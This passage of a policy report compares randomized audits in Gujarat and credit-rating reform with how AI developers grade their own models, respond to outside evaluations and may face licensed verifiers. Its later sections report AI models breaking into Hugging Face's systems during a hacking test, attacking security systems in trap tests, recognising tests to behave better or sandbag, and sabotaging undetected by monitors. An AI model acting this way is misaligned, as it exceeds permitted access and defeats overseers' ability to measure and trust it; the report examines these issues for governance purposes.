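The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of breaking the limits.

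The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution substantially but often remained over the limit, and plants that had been slightly over it changed little. This matches how the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a serious penalty.

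Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water. They describe these figures as far from definitive, partly because they left out some of what the plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part did the work

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants under the new rules got all of them together. Testing each one separately would have needed many more plants.

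The evidence on accuracy pay is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the other plants showed no such jump. Since all the plants under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, something else that changed for them that season could have caused the jump. Rechecks may also have mattered by themselves, because auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected any checking.

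A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, because the typical auditor would still have earned more by inventing the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average.

They argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor business, which works against the rechecks. If nobody rechecks the audits, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests, the assigned auditor has a reason to skip them. This argument is plausible, but it is not a result of the trial.

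### What India adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it across Gujarat in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie reports that, as of 2019, the regulator had not introduced the on-site rechecks and its own officials were still reviewing the audit reports. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle.

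Gujarat thus adopted a combination that the trial had not tested. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on how accurate the statewide audits have been. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but made no changes.

India now also has national rules, which assign auditors to projects at random but leave their fees to later guidelines (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Another clause lets auditors take work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself, which could weaken the reform if companies can use those audits to satisfy the regulator. The scheme has barely started. In March 2026 the government chose an agency to run it, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, and in late May the Council was still preparing the application forms for auditors.

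### Why the United States did not assign rating agencies

Credit ratings nearly got a similar reform in 2010. The US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board, overseen by the SEC, to choose which agency first rated each new structured security, such as a mortgage security or a CDO. Issuers would still have paid for the rating but could not have picked the agency.

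The final law replaced the board with a study. *15 U.S.C. § 78o–9* required the SEC to examine the conflicts of interest that arise when issuers pay and when subscribers pay, and whether a public or private body could assign rating agencies. Congress let the SEC decide whether such a system was necessary.

The SEC invited comments in its *Solicitation of Comment To Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) and published the study in December 2012. The law firm Orrick lists the three options the study considered: an assignment system, changes to an existing data-sharing rule, and new ways of paying agencies for accuracy. The study made no definitive recommendation, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, and proposed a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never created the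 board, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

The data-sharing rule requires issuers of structured securities to give other rating agencies the same information they give the agency they hired. An outside agency could use it to publish a second opinion, which would be the closest thing in credit ratings to Gujarat's repeat measurements. But nobody pays for that opinion, and agencies have rarely used the rule to provide one.

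Duflo and colleagues mention a smaller change from 2008, when New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee until it got a grade it liked, but the issuer still chose the agency.

Gujarat was also an easier place for reform. Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and the state already had dozens of certified audit firms to assign. The US had only three large rating agencies. Choosing among them at random would have removed the reward for pleasing an issuer, but would not have corrected the mistake about house prices that all three made.

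Assigning agencies at random might also have made them less careful. An agency that gets its work this way gains nothing from a reputation for accuracy, unless somebody measures its accuracy and pays it or assigns it work accordingly. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements showed within weeks how accurate the auditors were. A rating board would have had to wait for defaults, and during a housing boom careless ratings of mortgage securities could have looked accurate for years.

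### Other attempts to change the agencies' incentives

The European Commission proposed in 2011 making most issuers change rating agencies every few years. The law the EU adopted in 2013 required this only for re-securitisations, which are securities made from other securitised debts and included many CDOs. An agency could rate new re-securitisations backed by the same originator's assets for at most four years. Few banks were still creating them by then, and the EU banned most new ones from 2019, so there has been almost no chance to observe the rule's effect.

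Gujarat's old system gives some reason to doubt that rotating auditors would have done much to prevent false reports. Auditors already had to leave a plant after three years, yet they still falsely reported nearly a third of their readings as passes. The plant could choose their replacement, and a reputation for leniency helped an auditor find the next client.

China added a rating agency paid by investors but still let issuers choose their own agencies. An association of bond market institutions founded the new agency, China Bond Rating, in 2010. Its grades have generally been lower than those of the agencies that issuers pay. This fits the evidence that issuer payment inflates ratings, but lower grades aren't necessarily more accurate. No Chinese company defaulted on a publicly traded domestic bond until 2014, so the grades couldn't be checked against such defaults before then.

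American insurance regulators went further and stopped relying on the agencies for mortgage securities. The mass downgrades of these securities would have forced insurers to hold much more capital. In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate the losses on each security backed by home loans, and it later hired BlackRock to do the same for those backed by commercial mortgages. The issuer had no say in who assessed its security, much as in Gujarat.

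But the regulators changed the capital rule at the same time. An insurer's capital requirement now depended on how a security's expected loss compared with its value in the insurer's accounts. If the insurer had already written the security down far enough, it needed very little capital, even though the losses could turn out worse than PIMCO expected. The economists Becker, Opp and Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and that they bought more of the riskier new mortgage securities.

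Keeping the securities helped avoid forced sales in a weak market. The extra risk seems to have come mainly from the lower capital requirements, so it does not show that the commissioned estimates were worse than ratings. The case does show a limit of having the regulator pay. In a crisis, regulators may also want lenient treatment, because strict requirements could make the companies they supervise insolvent.

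### What a second inspector can measure

The Gujarat reform relied on pollution readings that a second inspector could repeat at the same chimney within days, before emissions had changed much. A large gap between the two sets of readings cast doubt on the auditor without anyone having to wait for people to fall ill. No comparable measurement exists for catastrophic AI risk. A second assessor could repeat a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, perhaps the same day, but agreement would confirm only the test result, not the chance of a catastrophe. Partly because these risks are so uncertain and developers' claims so expensive to verify, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most critical model tests, and suggests appointing other auditors from a pool according to their expertise. *Outsider Oversight*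 (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that all the audit systems it surveyed in other industries gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside assessors of AI have struggled to get. For assigned assessors to improve the honesty of AI safety tiers as much as the reform improved Gujarat's audits, they would need that access, and others would have to be able to repeat enough of their work to expose a careless or dishonest assessment. For the tiers to reduce catastrophic risk as well, the test results would have to track that risk, and a bad result would have to have consequences for the developer.

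## AI developers, 2023–2026: how tiers change and what outside findings lead to

Gujarat's plants chose and paid their own auditors, but the leading AI developers go further and grade their own models. Each developer's written policy lists a few dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. Outside evaluators test many of these models, but they can't change a model's level, and developers have seldom responded publicly to the evaluators' most serious findings.

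### What prompts a reassessment, and who decides

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it also analyses an individual model if it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, or if it decides that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

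Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being risky too, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

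Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reassesses when a new or changed product has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover, rather than on a fixed schedule. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and can include an old model with a new feature, such as letting customers train it further. OpenAI runs automated tests first. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reads the results, can ask for deeper tests, and recommends whether to treat the model as "High" or "Critical". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

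Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, it tests its strongest models regularly and sets an alert slightly below each level so it has time to prepare. Its own governance bodies then decide whether the safety case for a release is good enough.

Outsiders have trouble checking these decisions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, mean a model is safe, especially for biological weapons and hacking. It can also be unclear who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI says the team remains.

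Agreement on a model's level may not settle which safeguards it needs. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The framework calls for protection against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) when a company widely uses a model with High hacking ability internally. But it links part of the danger to such a model also being able to act alone for long periods. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project added that OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release.

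### Claude Opus 4: a stricter level without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It did so because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not concluded that it was. The threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that its earlier models reached this threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level.

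The decision followed from the burden of proof in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since October 2024, staff had needed to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold before the company could release it with ordinary safeguards. Uncertainty alone was therefore enough to move a model to a higher tier. Credit agencies tend to do the opposite. S&P, for example, behaves as if it waits for a borrower to drift nearly two notches before it changes the rating.

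Eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had made the new level easier to reach. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the company now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may well be right, but Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, much as S&P raised Oracle's debt limit when Oracle was about to need a higher one.

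By February 2026 Anthropic was having the same difficulty with its threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". If a model crossed the threshold, the policy required a written case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic did something close to this for Opus 4.6 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

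### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI's best-documented change came in August 2026. Earlier that summer, during a hacking test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon after, OpenAI began to suspect that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding it.

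| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
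| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI moved quickly at first. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the change kept many research jobs paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered.

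It's harder to judge whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. Under its framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra did so before the update. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and as of early December it doesn't appear to have published a new one.

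OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitors were meant to catch some of the rest, and OpenAI at first limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. These protections are substantial, but OpenAI chose them and decided they were enough without a published standard to compare them with.

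Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before release, when no customer's business depended on the model. Credit rating agencies hesitated most when a downgrade would cost their client a lot. A developer that found the same danger in a model with millions of users would have far more to lose by restricting it, and neither case shows what a developer would do then.

### How developers have loosened their rules

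In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to check because the company publishes a log of every revision. The table lists some of the changes that made the policy less demanding.

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
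| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | Every six months |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models that need the current one | Dropped |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most insiders | It excludes sophisticated ones |
| February 2026 | Pause if the necessary safeguards aren't ready | Recommend safeguards to the whole industry, without promising to meet them alone |
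| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see complete Risk Reports | At least 200 employees do, and the others see lightly edited versions |

Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Since July the company has had to disclose whenever it removes something from a public Risk Report. Anthropic also announces and logs its changes to the policy, so "quietly" describes them poorly.

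Some early rules were bad. Anthropic says that testing every three months made its teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and it had once missed that deadline by three days to improve the tests. It can be hard to tell whether a developer is correcting a mistaken rule or loosening one that has become inconvenient, just as it was hard to tell in 1997 whether the rating agencies were fixing their criteria or overreacting to the Asian crisis.

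Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated AI research are hard to judge. The company has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross it if overall AI progress is steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that steady progress may simply continue. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic drew it while its own models were getting close enough to the threshold to make the question urgent.

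The February rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the biggest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both points have merit. A company has its strongest reason to reconsider a promise to pause when pausing would hurt it badly, which is also when the promise matters most.

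Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a careless rival is close behind, it has not promised to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest 186-page report.

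OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

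OpenAI's conditions prevent it from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival, but they allow it to go most of the way there. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the number of dangerous models on the market grows, since each extra one adds less risk. If several developers had such a clause, one careless release could justify looser safeguards at all of them. There is no public record of OpenAI using the clause, and its delay of Astra is some evidence that it doesn't loosen its safeguards at the first opportunity.

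### What outside findings lead to

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examined whether developers act on what outsiders discover. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then looked for public evidence that the company or policymakers had responded.

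| Group of findings | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |
| Of the 211, findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 |
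| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

The study judged hazards by the developers' own safety frameworks, so companies can't easily dismiss the 211 findings as outside the hazards they had committed to address. Even so, only 25 of the 179 significant findings had a documented response that met the study's definition.

That definition is strict. The company must have taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and must have publicly described the step and attributed it to the finding. If an evaluator discovered a way to get weapons advice from a model and the developer blocked it the next morning without an announcement, that finding would still be among the 154. Developers can have good reasons to keep such a fix private, because describing it might help people get around it.

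The 86 percent may therefore include findings that companies fixed privately. If they had privately fixed half of the 154, the share left unfixed would be 43 percent. The true share can't be determined from the study, which doesn't claim that the companies did nothing.

Two other features of the data could make developers look less responsive than they are. First, the study covers only published reports. An evaluator with early access can tell a developer about a weakness before release, when it is easiest to fix, and companies may respond best to those findings, which often stay confidential. Second, developers may have had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

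S&P's response to breaches of its published thresholds is easier to measure because downgrades and lowered outlooks are public. Researchers could also compare companies that breached the thresholds with companies that didn't. The Belfer figures include no such comparison, so they don't show how often developers would have added the same safeguards anyway.

Secrecy is a problem even when the developer fixes a serious weakness, because customers who have read about it can't tell whether it's still there, and other evaluators can't check that the repair worked. The Belfer researchers want formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, modeled on oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

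### Why evaluators depend on developers

Evaluators depend on developers for access to models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The developers had done 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some took money from companies they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the remaining funding. The study could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed other ties.

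An evaluator that refuses developers' money still depends on them for access. Egan-Jones could rate a company without its cooperation because it worked from public accounts. Anyone can test an AI model after its release, but only the developer can provide it earlier, turn off its refusals so that evaluators can measure its capabilities, or show its full reasoning. An evaluator that publishes criticism might not be invited back. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* doesn't establish that fear of losing access has changed any result, and an evaluator that always found in the developer's favour would soon lose its value to everyone.

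METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does some of its testing in partnership with developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships in 2026 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes them partly as trials of how third-party evaluation could work. The developers have promised little access in advance. If OpenAI thinks a model warrants outside tests, its framework provides for them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

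Anthropic's written policy goes further. Outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't be teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar developers. They receive nearly complete Risk Reports, and apart from confidential details, they can publish whatever they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But Anthropic selects them, with the trust's approval. The policy requires a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

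Both companies have been using outside evaluators more, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls independent evaluations "critical" to safety.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, who know which results are worrying and which questions to ask. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

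The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

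The two accounts could both be partly true. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in, and someone can break those rules while trying to do the job well. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the rules were clear or whether OpenAI applied them evenly. But whichever account is right, the dismissals may affect evaluators, because an employee who isn't sure what they may tell METR now has a strong reason to say less, and METR couldn't tell what they had left out.

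### When models recognise tests

An assessor with full access still has to trust the tests, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Such a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use, which makes it look better aligned than it is. It may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look less capable than it is. Either behaviour can leave the model in a tier that understates its risk.

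Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate *g* when it recognises a test and at a rate *f* when it doesn't. The assessor will observe

*r* × *g* + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

If a model recognises 90 percent of tests as tests, never misbehaves in those and misbehaves in 4 percent of the rest, the assessor measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 percent. Once customers are using the model and it no longer mistakes its work for a test, the rate is 4 percent. Running a hundred times as many tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.4 percent more precisely.

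OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with traps based on the Hugging Face break-in. In these tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the traps related to Astra's training and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

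Assessors can try to catch a model that adjusts its behaviour for a test by reading its reasoning, but OpenAI found this harder with Astra than with its predecessor. When instructed to hide what it was doing, Astra could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, and don't show that it deceives its assessors unprompted. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions, though a model might recognise that some of those tests are tests.

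To deal with sandbagging, OpenAI's framework lets the company either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate. That assumption could move a model to a more dangerous level without any new evidence that it is dangerous, much as Anthropic's burden of proof did with Claude Opus 4.

Doubts of this kind would probably affect more than one model. Developers reuse tests from one model to the next, several of them rely on the same few evaluators, and companies build many products on a single model. Astra also powers the always-on agents that OpenAI calls dots. If researchers showed that models could recognise a widely used test, every danger level based on it would become doubtful at once, even though the models would be no more dangerous than before. The ratings of thousands of mortgage securities became doubtful in the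 same way when one shared assumption failed. Assessors would have to either raise many danger levels for lack of evidence or leave them in place based on a test they no longer trusted.

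## Licensed AI verifiers and mandatory insurance: who would pay and who could withdraw approval

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves which danger level their models have reached. US lawmakers have begun to bring in outside assessors. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers, and California and Connecticut are setting up schemes for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire such an organisation. Under all four measures, developers would normally choose their own assessors, as bond issuers choose their rating agencies.

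| Scheme | Status | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | What a good result brings | Who can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Bill | Developer, from licensed bodies | Not stated | No legal protection | Verifier, by reporting that its finding no longer holds |
| Illinois audit | Law; audits start in 2028 | Developer | Developer, as the auditor's client | A public report of compliance | No certificate to withdraw; a new audit follows each year |
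| Connecticut pilot | Law; runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | Developer, if it volunteers | Not stated | Evidence for some private lawsuits | Verifier |
| California's SB 813 | Law; agency must act by 2028 | Developer, if it volunteers | Not yet settled | No legal protection | Not yet settled |

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

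The bill would create two kinds of assessor. An auditor would check every year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. A licensed verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

To pass, a developer must reduce risk enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. A verifier could therefore accept more danger from a more useful model. If people expected more from AI during a boom, this standard could loosen even if every verifier were honest.

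The developer would hire both the auditor and the verifier. It could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The bill has no similar rule on verifiers' fees and doesn't specify who pays them. It leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to regulations that the Commerce Department would have to write within 180 days.

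Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would give a developer less chance to delay bad news, as Enron did when it persuaded Moody's to hold back a downgrade its committee had already approved.

The bill also sets deadlines for withdrawing a favourable finding:

- The verifier has seven days to report that an earlier finding is no longer valid.
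- The developer then has seven days to tell the verifier what it will do about the problem.
- The verifier has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.
- The government must receive the developer's response and the verifier's opinion within 21 days of the developer getting the report.

New information is enough to start this process, so the process covers a model that becomes less safe because someone has published a new attack. But the first seven days begin only once the verifier has decided, so it could investigate for three months, as S&P can with a watch listing, without missing a deadline.

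Withdrawing the finding would not take the model off the market. The developer must respond to the recommended fixes, but the bill itself sets no penalty if the verifier finds the response inadequate. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days at first, and later for renewable 90-day periods.

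The Commerce Department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had passed turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make. This exception gives a verifier that discovers its own mistake a good reason to report it, which the rating agency in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model often lacked. But verifiers might also protect their licences by listing every weakness they can think of, which would make their reports less useful.

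The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A careless verifier could therefore lose its licence and future business, but would rarely have to pay for the harm.

The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. This resembles the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial, but those were guaranteed and done at random, while the bill leaves rechecks to officials' discretion.

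### What the three states have passed

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025, the immunity had become a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. Verifiers would also have had to decertify models that no longer met their requirements.

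The final law is much weaker. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption and the decertification duty were dropped before the bill became law. Some commentators thought the bill had died, but the governor signed it on 9 September 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)). It requires a state agency to act by 1 January 2028 on how it will select and regulate verifiers. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. Without a legal reward, developers might take part only if customers or insurers ask them to.

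Connecticut kept a small reward for passing verification. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which the governor signed in June, lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. Taking part is voluntary, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such schemes. If someone sues over an injury or property damage, a developer whose model passed can use this as evidence, as long as the verifier checked for that kind of harm. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency, and loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required fix.

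Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets. The state could therefore approve several different standards, and a developer could choose the verifier with the easiest one, much as issuers shop for ratings.

Connecticut's verifiers need procedures for suspending and revoking a pass. They must reassess a model after a material change to it, such as new training data or a new intended use. A newly discovered attack is not such a change, so verifiers would depend on their own monitoring to catch it.

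The state can remove a verifier for several reasons, including when its methods were materially deficient and a model it passed causes harm that the verifier should have caught. The law doesn't specify what happens to the models that verifier has passed. With no more than five verifiers, removing one could put many models' passes in doubt at once.

Of the three, only Illinois requires outside assessment. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer hires the auditor, who must have technical expertise. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer. The developer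 must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and reports any failure to comply (DLA Piper, 2026). It also assesses the developer's internal controls (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, and so could one that dropped a difficult promise from its framework before the audit.

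If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Illinois would probably have to stop enforcing its audit requirement, because the bill bars states from imposing such duties on AI developers. The federal audit that replaced it would have much the same scope.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version of this idea "regulatory markets". Governments would decide the level of safety they want and license private regulators to achieve it, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned his version into model legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ball later went to work for OpenAI.

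The main argument for private verifiers is that governments know less about frontier AI than its developers and can't update rules fast enough. Even OpenAI had not finished updating its framework when Astra reached the Critical level, and a legislature would probably have been slower. Private verifiers can hire specialists and change their tests without waiting for a new law. Fathom adds that competition would encourage them to improve their methods, and that a licence would make them accountable for real-world results. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the FRONTIER Act because it leaves technical standards out of the law and has the government step in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

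### Weil's objection

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, replies in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that competition would make verifiers more lenient, not more accurate. He argues that verifiers would depend on repeat business from the developers they assess, as rating agencies depended on the banks that issued mortgage securities. If a pass also protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would concentrate on whatever earned the pass and neglect other ways to make its models safer.

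The research on credit ratings mostly supports him. S&P's and Moody's ratings became higher and less informative in industries where Fitch grew, and S&P's ratings for fusion deals rose after it lost that market.

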